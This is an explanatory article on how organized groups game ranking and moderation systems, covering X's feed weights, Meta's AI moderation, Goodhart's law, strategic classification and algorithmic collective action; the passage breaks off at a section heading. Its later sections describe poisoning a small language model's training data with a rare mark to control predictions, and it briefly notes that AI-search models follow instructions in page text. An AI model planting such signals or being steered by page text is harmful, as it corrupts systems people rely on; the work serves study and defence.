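# How organized groups adapt to changes in AI ranking and moderation

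## How ranking and moderation systems decide, and who tries to influence them

Social networks, search engines and AI assistants hold far more material than anyone could read, so software has to choose what to show. A ranking system decides the order in which people see items, or which sources an AI answer uses. A moderation system decides what may stay up. Both kinds of decision affect who makes money and wins votes, so when a company changes how its software makes them, organized groups study the change and alter what they post, click, report or publish to benefit from it. Researchers call this strategic adaptation, meaning a deliberate change of behaviour to get a better result from a scoring rule. Marketers do it openly, while governments' covert propaganda teams use false names. Political parties, activists, hate groups, music fans and couriers who work through an app also do it.

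### How a ranking system turns signals into an order

A ranking system starts from signals, which are observable inputs such as a link, a vote, a report or a word. In a social feed, they include whom the viewer follows and what the viewer liked last week. The software combines them into one score per post. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes the usual method, in which the score is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that this viewer will click, comment, share and so on. The software then sorts the posts from highest score to lowest.

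X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example. According to X's (2026) description of the code behind its default "For You" feed, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the viewer follows and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the viewer has engaged with. It then removes duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors, scores the rest, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. In August 2026 X also published the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside the company can check whether the site runs the published code.

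Suppose a tenants' union's photograph of a mouldy stairwell and a baker's picture of a loaf could fill the same place in one viewer's feed. Three terms, for likes, replies and reports, are enough to show the arithmetic. The weights for a like and a reply are the August figures that Hutchinson (2026) passed on to marketers in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. The weight for a report comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the same code. The probabilities are invented.

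| Predicted action | Weight | Stairwell: chance | Stairwell: points | Loaf: chance | Loaf: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 0.150 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.153** | | **0.102** |

The stairwell post ranks first, although the viewer is twice as likely to like the loaf post. If the platform cuts the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the stairwell post's score drops to 0.033 and the loaf post's to 0.082, so the loaf post ranks first even though nobody has posted anything new.

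*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, and that a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score noticeably. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude from the weight of −234 that one report cancels 468 likes. Small changes in a prediction still matter. If the predicted probability of a report from this viewer rose from 0.02% to 0.1%, the stairwell's score would fall below zero. The published code does not show how far an organized wave of reports can shift that prediction.

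The real formula adds about sixty terms and then adjusts the total. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Eight posts by eight different authors avoid this reduction, though a later step also thins out similar posts.

A system's objective is the quantity engineers build it to maximize, which here is predicted engagement. The designers would presumably prefer to maximize something closer to the value a person gets from the feed, but they can't measure that, so they use proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for it. A reply is a fair proxy for interest but a poor one when it is an insult, and the sum counts both kinds equally. Anyone who can produce replies can therefore gain rank without offering anything of value. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at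 it.

### How a moderation system decides

Moderation begins with a company's written policy, such as a ban on threats. Because no staff could read everything, the company trains a moderation classifier, a model that labels content as allowed or not allowed under the policy. The classifier typically gives each post a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the post is to break the rule. The company picks a threshold, and the system acts on posts that score above it.

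At any threshold, the system will remove some innocent posts (false positives) and leave up some violating ones (false negatives). If 100 of 10,000 posts are threats, a classifier with a threshold of 0.9 might catch 60 of them and remove 20 innocent posts. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might catch 90 threats but remove 300 innocent posts. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but at any given quality, the company can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other.

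X makes that tradeoff differently for different audiences. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, 26 of X's visibility checks apply only when the viewer does not follow the author. They include a spam classifier that X tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which means more false positives. A post can therefore be hidden from non-followers while followers still see it. These stricter checks matter most to groups trying to reach new audiences.

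User reports flag posts that the classifier misses. A reported post usually goes to a queue, where a human or automated reviewer compares it with the policy. If the post is removed, its author can often appeal. Outsiders can try to influence the classifier through their choice of words, the queue through the volume of complaints, and the policy through public pressure.

### Language models as rankers, moderators and writers

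Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now used for all of these jobs. X's ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use, adapted from xAI's Grok-1. It predicts a viewer's next actions instead of words. X reports that its engineers removed every hand-made feature and that the model learns relevance from users' engagement histories. PiunikaWeb (2026) concluded within days of the January release that old tricks such as stuffing a post with hashtags would no longer help much. With fewer fixed features to exploit, a group has to influence the behaviour the model learns from.

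In moderation, the shift is largest at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta had used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, and had paid contractors to review posts by hand, before it began testing tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026. In a statement carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Meta argued that the new systems suit areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as scams and drug sales.

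Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its AI moderation systems work. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that they should leave alone. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays both accounts. They are compatible because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve even while the systems get worse at handling one language or one kind of joke. Averages are less informative when it comes to organized groups, which have every reason to look for the weak spots.

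Language models also write answers in AI search, where a service retrieves web pages and has a model reply with citations. The service ranks pages to decide which to retrieve, and the model then chooses which of their statements to repeat. A shop ranked sixth on a traditional results page might still get a few visits, but if the written answer leaves it out, the reader may never learn that it exists. The wording of a page can also influence results in a new way, because the model reading it follows instructions written in ordinary language.

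### Three kinds of change

What has changed matters a good deal to anyone trying to adapt, but companies and reporters tend to describe every adjustment as a change to "the algorithm".

A new objective changes what the system maximizes. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, outlined models that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) presents this as a turn towards reading time, but adds that X had not explained the rollout or how much weight the new predictions would have relative to existing signals, so it is unclear whether the objective has changed. Viewing time already counted in the August formula, at 0.004 points per predicted second, so 125 seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty. At that weight, better predictions would barely change which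 posts rank well. If reading to the end became the main term, posts that draw angry replies from people who read only the first line would lose their advantage, and groups that rely on them would have to write different posts.

Designers who change a weight or replace a model are still pursuing the same objective by different means. The distinction is one of degree, because a large enough change in a weight amounts to a new objective. X's switch to a Grok-based ranker in January 2026 is an example of a change in means. The model was new, but the ranker still multiplied probabilities by weights and added the results, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had described when Twitter first published its formula in 2023. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported another example in July, a boost for replies from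 people the reader follows.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a change in one weight is easy to misread. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, tracked the weight of a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December and concluded that the penalty had become harsher. But the weight of a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

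A new rule attaches a fixed consequence to a condition. On 19 November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, replies add nothing to the score of a post with the reply label, however many the model predicts. Mick found that the December release looks up these labels while building a feed, but the public code is missing one last switch, so it is unclear whether the rule is in force. In moderation, adding a clause to the written policy creates a new rule, while retraining a classifier or shifting a threshold changes the model or a weight and leaves the policy as it was.

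### Who tries to influence the decisions

Marketers want sales, and they are the easiest group to observe because they publish their advice. After X's January release, VentureBeat urged companies to have employees and partners react to an announcement together, within minutes of it appearing. Political parties and campaigns want votes and, well before polling day, attention for the issues that favour them. State-linked operators work for a government, usually without admitting it, and want to change what an audience at home or abroad believes.

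Activist groups want visibility for a cause, and some also want to silence their opponents. Hate groups want to gain recruits and silence the people they target, so the report button is at least as useful to them as the feed. Worker collectives want better pay from apps that assign jobs and set fares by formula. Fans want their favourite artist at the top of a chart or a list of trending topics, and they often organize for it with great discipline and no budget.

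These categories overlap, since a party may hire a marketing agency and a government may pay one to pose as activists. Strategic adaptation is not always deceptive, and it can help readers, as when a charity learns to write clearer headlines. All these groups can influence many signals at once because they can coordinate in ways a lone user cannot.

### From the announcement to the wearing off

When X published its weights on 13 August 2026, advice on how to use them appeared the same day. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that a shared link was worth forty times a like and that most people were still wrongly optimizing for likes. The trade press had the list of weights by 17 August, and by 28 August Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, was explaining to musicians and marketers what the code meant for promoting music. Labels against posts that fish for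 replies and shares followed fourteen weeks after the release. Mick also found a check in the code for "copy link bait", posts that ask readers to copy the link. Copying the link had the highest published weight among the actions Hutchinson listed.

The dates are consistent with a full cycle of announcement, exploitation and repair, but they don't establish one. These accounts show what people were advised to do, but none counts how many posts begged for links before or after 13 August. X may also have planned the labels all along. Some of the advice was wrong. Malk warned that a single report can destroy a post, which is the same misreading that produced the figure of 468 likes. Groups respond to what they believe about a system, and for a while those beliefs can differ a good deal from what the system does.

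## Strategic adaptation: how people respond to a known scoring rule

Computer scientists have a general model of how groups respond when a company such as X publishes its ranking weights. An institution publishes a rule, and the people it scores can adjust the features it measures, though each change takes money or effort. Researchers built the model around loans, school admissions and spam filters, but it applies to a feed with little change. A post replaces the applicant, and a slot near the top replaces the loan.

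### Gaming, improvement and drift

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count books when deciding whom to admit. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that parents could then fill an attic with unread books. The paper calls this gaming and uses the word only for tactics that break no rule. A broader definition of gaming, which also covers fake accounts, is strategic adaptation that raises the score without improving what the designer wants to measure. Parents who buy the books and read them with their children have also adapted strategically, but this counts as improvement because they have changed what the school cares about.

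People can sometimes raise the same signal by either improving or lying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe a lender who looks at an applicant's income, a credential and self-reported assets. The applicant can raise the income figure by earning more or by lying. The credential takes real work, while the applicant can raise the asset figure only by lying.

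Data also change for reasons unrelated to the scoring rule, as when searches for fans rise in a heatwave. Machine-learning researchers call this drift, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate it from strategic adaptation, because both show up as old patterns failing. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues isolate the change that a model causes by assuming that the data depend only on which model is in use, so the same model would produce the same data at any date. If so, a company could bring back an old formula and see whether the old behaviour returned. But groups that have learned a trick may not unlearn it, so it would prove little if the old behaviour did not return. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the harder task of detecting, in a continuous stream of data, the drift that a model's own predictions cause.

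### Four ways a proxy fails

The economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. A platform that uses replies as a proxy for how much readers value a post could be affected by all four.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so the posts with the most replies tend to be both valuable and lucky. If value and luck follow bell curves of the same width, a post four points above average on replies is, on average, only two points above average on value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since a designer can discount the score by the expected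 noise. The discount corrects the estimate but doesn't remove the noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that every inexact measure has this problem.

The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Posts with twenty replies may well be better than posts with five, but a post with twenty thousand is often a hostile argument. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

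In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the designer's own intervention destroys the correlation between the measure and the goal. For example, building enough windmills on a windy site will slow the wind that made the site attractive. Similarly, a platform that puts "What do you think?" under every post will get more replies without anyone valuing the posts more.

Unlike these variants, which occur even if nobody reacts to the ranking, the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals who sees the metric and acts on it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model, the platform's metric is *M* = *G* + *X*, where *G* is its goal and *X* is anything else that raises the score. A seller who wants people to see an advertisement writes posts that combine it with a lot of *X*, such as a question that begs for answers. Advertisements and such questions need not go together across the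 whole site, but they do among the posts that the platform selects for the top, so the platform's selection now serves the seller.

The seller can cause any of the other three failures on purpose, by pushing posts into the extreme range, adding to the noise or setting the metric directly. A correction that works against noise can also fail against someone who studies the correction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how a proxy score and a true score diverge as a language model optimizes harder. It excludes the adversarial variant from its results because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and it similarly warns that the regularities it found may break down once models can.

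*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects, with some justification, that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful. It also objects that the category's definition refers to agents while the others refer to statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant do divide the category into subtypes, including the cobra effect, in which the incentive itself creates the motive. The name comes from a story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A fund that pays authors per view can create a motive in the same way. A propaganda office already has a motive, so cutting the payments won't discourage it.

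The damage from optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, and that long tails, where a few items are hugely overrated, favour the strong law. Organized groups produce such items when they adapt to a scoring rule.

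### Jury and Contestant

Hardt and colleagues modeled the adversarial case as a game between two players, Jury, which represents the institution, and Contestant, which represents the people it judges. A true rule *h* labels each person +1 (qualified) or −1 (unqualified), and a function *c*(*x*, *y*) gives the cost of changing a person's features from *x* to *y*.

1. Jury, who knows the costs, the population and the true rule, publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1).
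2. Contestant sees *f* and moves each person from *x* to Δ(*x*), the features *y* that maximize *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*), meaning that the decision after the move matches what the person deserved before it.

The last step treats every change as gaming, because changing one's features never alters the true label. Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2, so a rejected person changes their features only if they can get accepted at a cost below 2. Jury can predict these changes for any classifier, so it can choose the one that does best after everyone has responded. This choice and the response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution of a game in which one player commits first and the other replies. In a second version of the game, Jury doesn't know the true rule and has to learn from labelled examples.

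The difficulty of Jury's task depends on the cost *c*(*x*, *y*) of moving from state *x* to state *y*. Costs are separable if *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. In the simplest case, each state has a fixed cost, moving to a state with a higher cost requires the difference, and moving to one with a lower cost is free. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For a spammer, the cost is a less useful message, because a message without its link to malware passes the filter but earns less.

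With separable costs, anyone who can reach some acceptable state can reach the one with the lowest cost. Jury therefore loses nothing by accepting every state that costs at least as much, so the problem reduces to finding one cost threshold, however many features there are. The algorithm tries the thresholds that matter for its sample, counts the mistakes that would remain after everyone who could reach each threshold had done so, and keeps the one with the fewest. Given enough examples, it comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes, with high probability. It also runs fast where the true rule is hard to learn, because people's movements obscure the rule's fine detail. The resulting classifier weights features by how hard they are to fake, which may be quite different from how well they predict.

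People can often manipulate a score in several ways, each with different costs. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to costs that are the minimum of *k* separable ones, but its running time grows exponentially with *k*. For general costs, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, even if the costs behave like ordinary distances and Jury knows everyone's true label. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can come within 1/|*X*|^η of the best possible score on every instance, where |*X*| is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. This theorem concerns worst cases and very fine precision, so it leaves open whether a platform could get a decent approximation for the costs its users actually face. In encouraging experiments on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the algorithm beat a standard classifier even when the costs were roughly guessed and there was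 only a little gaming.

### Who pays for a higher bar

Suppose an institution wants to accept candidates of quality 0.6 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. Acceptance is worth 1 to a candidate, and faking costs 5 per point of quality. Nobody will spend more than 1, so nobody will fake more than 0.2. If the institution publishes a bar of 0.6, everyone from 0.4 up passes. (A candidate at exactly 0.4 breaks even, and by convention moves.)

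An institution that foresees this publishes a bar of 0.8. A candidate at 0.6 can just reach it, while one at 0.59 would have to spend 1.05 and doesn't try. The institution now admits the right people, but a candidate at 0.65, whom it always wanted, has to spend 0.75 on faking to get in, when an honest rule would have required no faking. If quality is spread evenly over the scale, the options compare as follows.

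| Published bar | Lowest true quality that passes | Wrong decisions | Average cost to a qualified candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0% | 0.25 |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls the quantity in the last column the social burden, which is the expected cost to a qualified person of being accepted. The paper assumes that appearing less qualified is free and that appearing more qualified costs more the larger the change. Under those conditions, it proves that any bar that makes the institution more accurate than the naive one also increases the burden. The Stackelberg bar gives the most accuracy, with the highest burden of any bar worth considering. The theorem doesn't establish where an institution should stop, but the table suggests that the last gains in accuracy add the most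 burden. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 removes half the errors and adds a quarter of the full burden, while removing the other half adds the remaining three quarters.

The usual way of measuring the learner's performance hides this. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), which extends the game to many rounds, notes that manipulation harms the learner only when the person is unqualified. Accepting a qualified candidate who cheated counts as a correct decision, however much of a burden the cheating was for them.

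The burden also falls unevenly. If faking costs a second group 10 per point, its qualified members face an average cost of 0.5 at the 0.8 bar, twice as much as the first group. Those between 0.6 and 0.7 give up because reaching the bar would cost them more than acceptance is worth. Milli and colleagues prove that, under two definitions of disadvantage, such gaps widen as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate the result with American credit scores. On a search engine, the second group might be volunteer-run sites that can't pay for optimization.

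If the 5 that candidates spend per point improved their real quality, the 0.6 bar would be right after all, because those who climbed from 0.4 would deserve their places. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) analyses this case. People work on whichever feature raises the score most per unit of effort, and the designer can learn a good rule from examples. But the proof assumes that the designer sees who is qualified after people have responded. Old data doesn't contain this information, so someone has to try the rule on real users.

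Institutions can also deter faking by checking claims instead of raising the bar. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, faking lowers an applicant's expected payoff by a fixed amount plus the chance of detection times the loss from being caught. In their example, earning a credential honestly lowers the payoff by 0.6, faking one's assets lowers it by 0.2, and being caught lowers it by a further 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking lowers the expected payoff by 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it lowers the expected payoff by 1.0, so the same applicant earns the credential. If the same stakes applied to the example with the 0.6 bar, checks that catch half of all fakes would eliminate the gain from faking without raising the bar or burdening honest candidates.

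Checks cost money and sometimes lead to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when there is just enough checking to act as a deterrent. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild penalties. Platforms that close accounts without explanation may be making the firm's choice.

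### Retraining, and where it stops

Companies usually notice that performance has slipped, collect fresh data and retrain, rather than solving for an equilibrium. In the example, suppose the institution starts with a bar of 0.60 and later learns who was qualified. After each round, it compares bars in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that would have made the fewest mistakes on the applications it just received.

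Fakers raise their scores exactly to the bar, because going higher takes more effort. In the first round, they are the people with true scores from 0.4 to 0.6, all of them unqualified, so the best bar on that data is 0.61. The fakers then move to 0.61. As the bar rises, they include more and more qualified people, who now have to fake too. At 0.70, half the fakers are qualified, and a bar of 0.71 would reject slightly more qualified people than unqualified ones, so retraining stops. A tenth of all decisions are still wrong, and the institution can't tell from its data that a bar of 0.80 would get every one right.

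Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model θ as its expected loss on *D*(θ), the data that result from deploying it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. In strategic classification, this is the institution's Stackelberg choice. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on *D*(θ), so retraining on those data returns the same model. The bar of 0.70 is stable but not optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there never contradict the model.

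An optimal model can misstate the probability of the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. For illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. Ignoring the feedback gives θ = 0.2. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at 0.25, where the predicted and true chances of heads are both 75%. The optimal θ is one third. That model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

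A feed can reduce its errors by learning what viewers like or by making viewers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second approach steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" here means only that the institution's loss is minimized, and people who use the feed might not welcome the result.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With a further condition on the loss, the stable and optimal models are also close together. These guarantees don't cover the creeping bar, because its loss is a count of mistakes, which changes in jumps rather than along a curve. When the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 otherwise.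 Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, although the optimal prediction is 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from optimal, and identifies conditions under which a designer can minimize the performative risk directly.

### Loosening the assumptions

The basic game assumes that Jury knows what manipulation costs, that people know the rule and respond perfectly, that they act separately, and that they play once. No platform meets all of these conditions, and later work has relaxed each.

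*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that has no access to people's real features or to their costs of changing the features they present. It observes only the presented features and, afterwards, whether each person was qualified. The model assumes that only unqualified people manipulate their features, because a spam filter shouldn't depend on honest senders rewriting their mail. The paper measures the learner's Stackelberg regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed rule, accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. For a broad family of cost functions, including squared distance, the average regret shrinks towards zero.

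*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured how hard it is for people to change the behavior a model uses to classify them. The study involved 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers paid participants to change particular habits and found that outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and that the average length of calls was easier to change than its variability. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, for instance, high earners. Revealing the decision rule cut the performance of standard models by 23% on average, but cut that of a model that accounted for how hard each habit was to change by about 8%. This is the best evidence that planning for people's responses helps outside a simulation, though the participants were individuals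 seeking small rewards, not organized groups.

The cost of manipulation measured under one rule may not hold under the next. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models two stages, where the cost of manipulation in the second depends on the rule used in the first. A group that has already bought a thousand accounts to beat one rule will spend less to attack the next.

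**Knowledge and rationality.** People misread rules even when they can see them. One example is the claim that one report on X cancels 468 likes. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave participants the weights of a scoring rule and a budget for improving their features. People tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important, especially when the rule had many features or very unequal weights. Such mistakes can leave the institution worse off than if everyone gamed the rule perfectly, because qualified people may fall short of the threshold while unqualified people exceed it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also replaces the assumption that applicants are perfectly rational with a more realistic one.

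The basic game also assumes that everyone wants the same label. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample from early Covid-19 testing rules, under which some low-paid workers without sick leave preferred not to qualify. The paper finds that such conflicting preferences need not increase the number of examples a learner requires. But if the same change is harder for some people than for others, even a linear rule with two features can become impossible to learn from any number of examples. Each person in the model still changes only their own features, so it leaves out organized complaints about someone else's post.

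A spammer who expects to keep operating may let some messages fail now so that the filter learns the wrong rule. To limit this, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, recommend algorithms that react slowly. If an agent values each later round at a fraction γ of the one before, and the learner waits *D* rounds before using what it observes, the agent can gain at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) by misleading it. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05, where 1 is the most the agent could win in a single round. But the delay also slows the learner's response to accurate information, which is a drawback for a platform under attack.

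Results from 2026 show how quickly these problems become computationally intractable. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) use a number, ρ, to measure how strongly the data respond to the model. Simple retraining finds a stable point when ρ is below 1, but when ρ is barely above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method. They also show that in strategic classification it is hard to find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that changing any single label would not improve. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that allocating inspections is NP-hard if the institution has a fixed cap on them and people can fake through overlapping sets of features. Replacing the cap with a price per inspection makes the problem tractable.

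Learning from examples can fail as well. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a family of rules on the number line that is about as easy to learn as any family can be, but that no amount of data is enough to learn once each person can move a fixed distance. Each rule accepts a few isolated points, whose distant decimal places encode which points the rule accepts, so no two rules share an accepted point. Once people can move, those decimals stop mattering, and the rules can produce every possible pattern of acceptance. The construction is artificial, and they also prove that learnability returns if arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons are enough to describe both the rules and the effort each move takes. Linear rules, decision trees and common neural networks all meet this condition, so practical systems are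 more likely to be limited by computing time than by a shortage of data.

Nearly all of this work assumes that each person decides alone, based on what they stand to gain or lose. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting people imitate their peers, as when a trick spreads through a forum of marketers. But imitators still decide for themselves, whereas an organized group can pool money and accounts and have some members act at a loss so that others gain.

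## What a coordinated group can do that individuals cannot

Many defences against gaming limit what any one person can do. Suppose a music chart counts at most ten plays a day from each account. One fan can add only ten plays a day to a song that has 40,000, but 5,000 fans who each stay within the limit can add 50,000 and more than double its count. As Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) point out in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, a group can also influence an algorithm that learns from its users, even when no single user can.

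A group that supplies enough of a platform's training data can also change the rule the platform learns. In the game between Jury and Contestant, by contrast, each person takes the published rule as given and adjusts to get a favourable result.

Some training methods limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. Differential privacy, for instance, does this by adding noise during training. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that differential privacy can impede groups too. But the formal guarantee of differential privacy covers individuals, and it weakens as the group grows.

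### Planting and erasing a signal

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic model. A fraction α of users agree on a way to change their own data. The platform then learns from the mixture *P* = α*P*₁ + (1 − α)*P*₀, where *P*₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and *P*₁ is the distribution of the group's altered data. The paper examines how the group's success, *S*(α), grows with α.

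One aim is to plant a signal, which means getting the platform to associate some mark with a label the group wants. Freelancers, for example, might want the platform to classify a marked résumé as a software developer's. Each member adds the mark to a résumé and, where possible, changes its label. *S*(α) is the probability that an ordinary résumé would get the desired label if someone added the mark.

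For an ideal classifier, which always picks the most common label for what it sees, success has a lower bound:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and Δ is the largest lead that any rival label has over the desired one among marked items. The subtracted term compares the evidence against the group, (1 − α)ξΔ, with the group's own evidence, α. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version, with extra terms for imperfect classifiers, which Hardt and colleagues had corrected in a 2024 revision. In the worst case, where Δ = 1, the formula guarantees the following.

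| Group's share of the data | Mark in 1 of 1,000 ordinary items | Mark in 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | no guarantee | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.9% |

Hardt and colleagues define critical mass as the smallest share of users needed to reach a given level of success. For 90% success, a share about ten times the mark's natural frequency is enough, so a rare mark matters more than a large membership. Taken literally, the formula even guarantees success to a single user whose mark appears nowhere else, because an ideal classifier needs only one example, but real models need more.

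The researchers trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict people's computing skills from their résumés on a freelancing platform. Group members marked their résumés with a formatting symbol that the résumés did not otherwise use. When members could change both the text and the skill label, they controlled the prediction with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or under 0.5%. When they could change only the text, the group had to recruit people who already had the desired label, and it needed about 10% of them, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés. Even then, the model added the label to its list of predicted skills but did not reliably rank it first.

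More thorough training made the model easier to influence, so a platform can't solve the problem just by training its model better. A small percentage may still be a lot of people, since 0.5% of a platform's 100 million records is half a million. The percentage may not be what matters, however, because Hardt and colleagues cite earlier theory in which a fixed number of altered examples is enough if the model can memorize them.

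On a feed that learns from engagement, posts correspond to the résumés and viewers' responses to the labels. A group whose members both publish posts and respond to them can influence both the posts and the responses that the feed learns to associate with them.

A group may also want the platform to ignore something, which the paper calls erasing a signal. Suppose video makers don't want length to affect ranking. They leave their videos unchanged but give each one the label that is most likely given everything about the video except its length. The group succeeds to the extent that the platform makes the same prediction with and without knowing the length. The less useful length is for predicting the label, the smaller the group needs to be. No single video maker knows how every kind of video usually performs, but members can work it out by pooling their records.

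### What members learn by pooling their data

The original bound depends on quantities, such as ξ, that a group may not know. Gauthier and colleagues estimate them from the members' own records, so a group can calculate a guaranteed level of success before anyone alters their data. If the group learns it is too small, it can call off the action before members take on any risk from altering data.

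In a simulation of a platform where a million people rate cars, campaigners tried to attach the label "Poor" to certain SUVs. The calculated requirement was about 10% of users, but just under 5% was enough. Campaigners who wanted only to prevent the label "Excellent" needed about 3%, against a calculated 10%. Groups that rely on these estimates will therefore tend to recruit more people than they need.

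Quadrupling the membership roughly halves the error in the group's estimates. One percent of a large platform's users therefore know more about the system than one percent of a small platform's users, so Gauthier and colleagues conclude that large platforms may be more exposed. Their calculation assumes that members resemble the rest of the population, which they admit is doubtful. For example, people who campaign against SUVs probably have little data on SUVs to contribute.

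### Mistakes and rival groups

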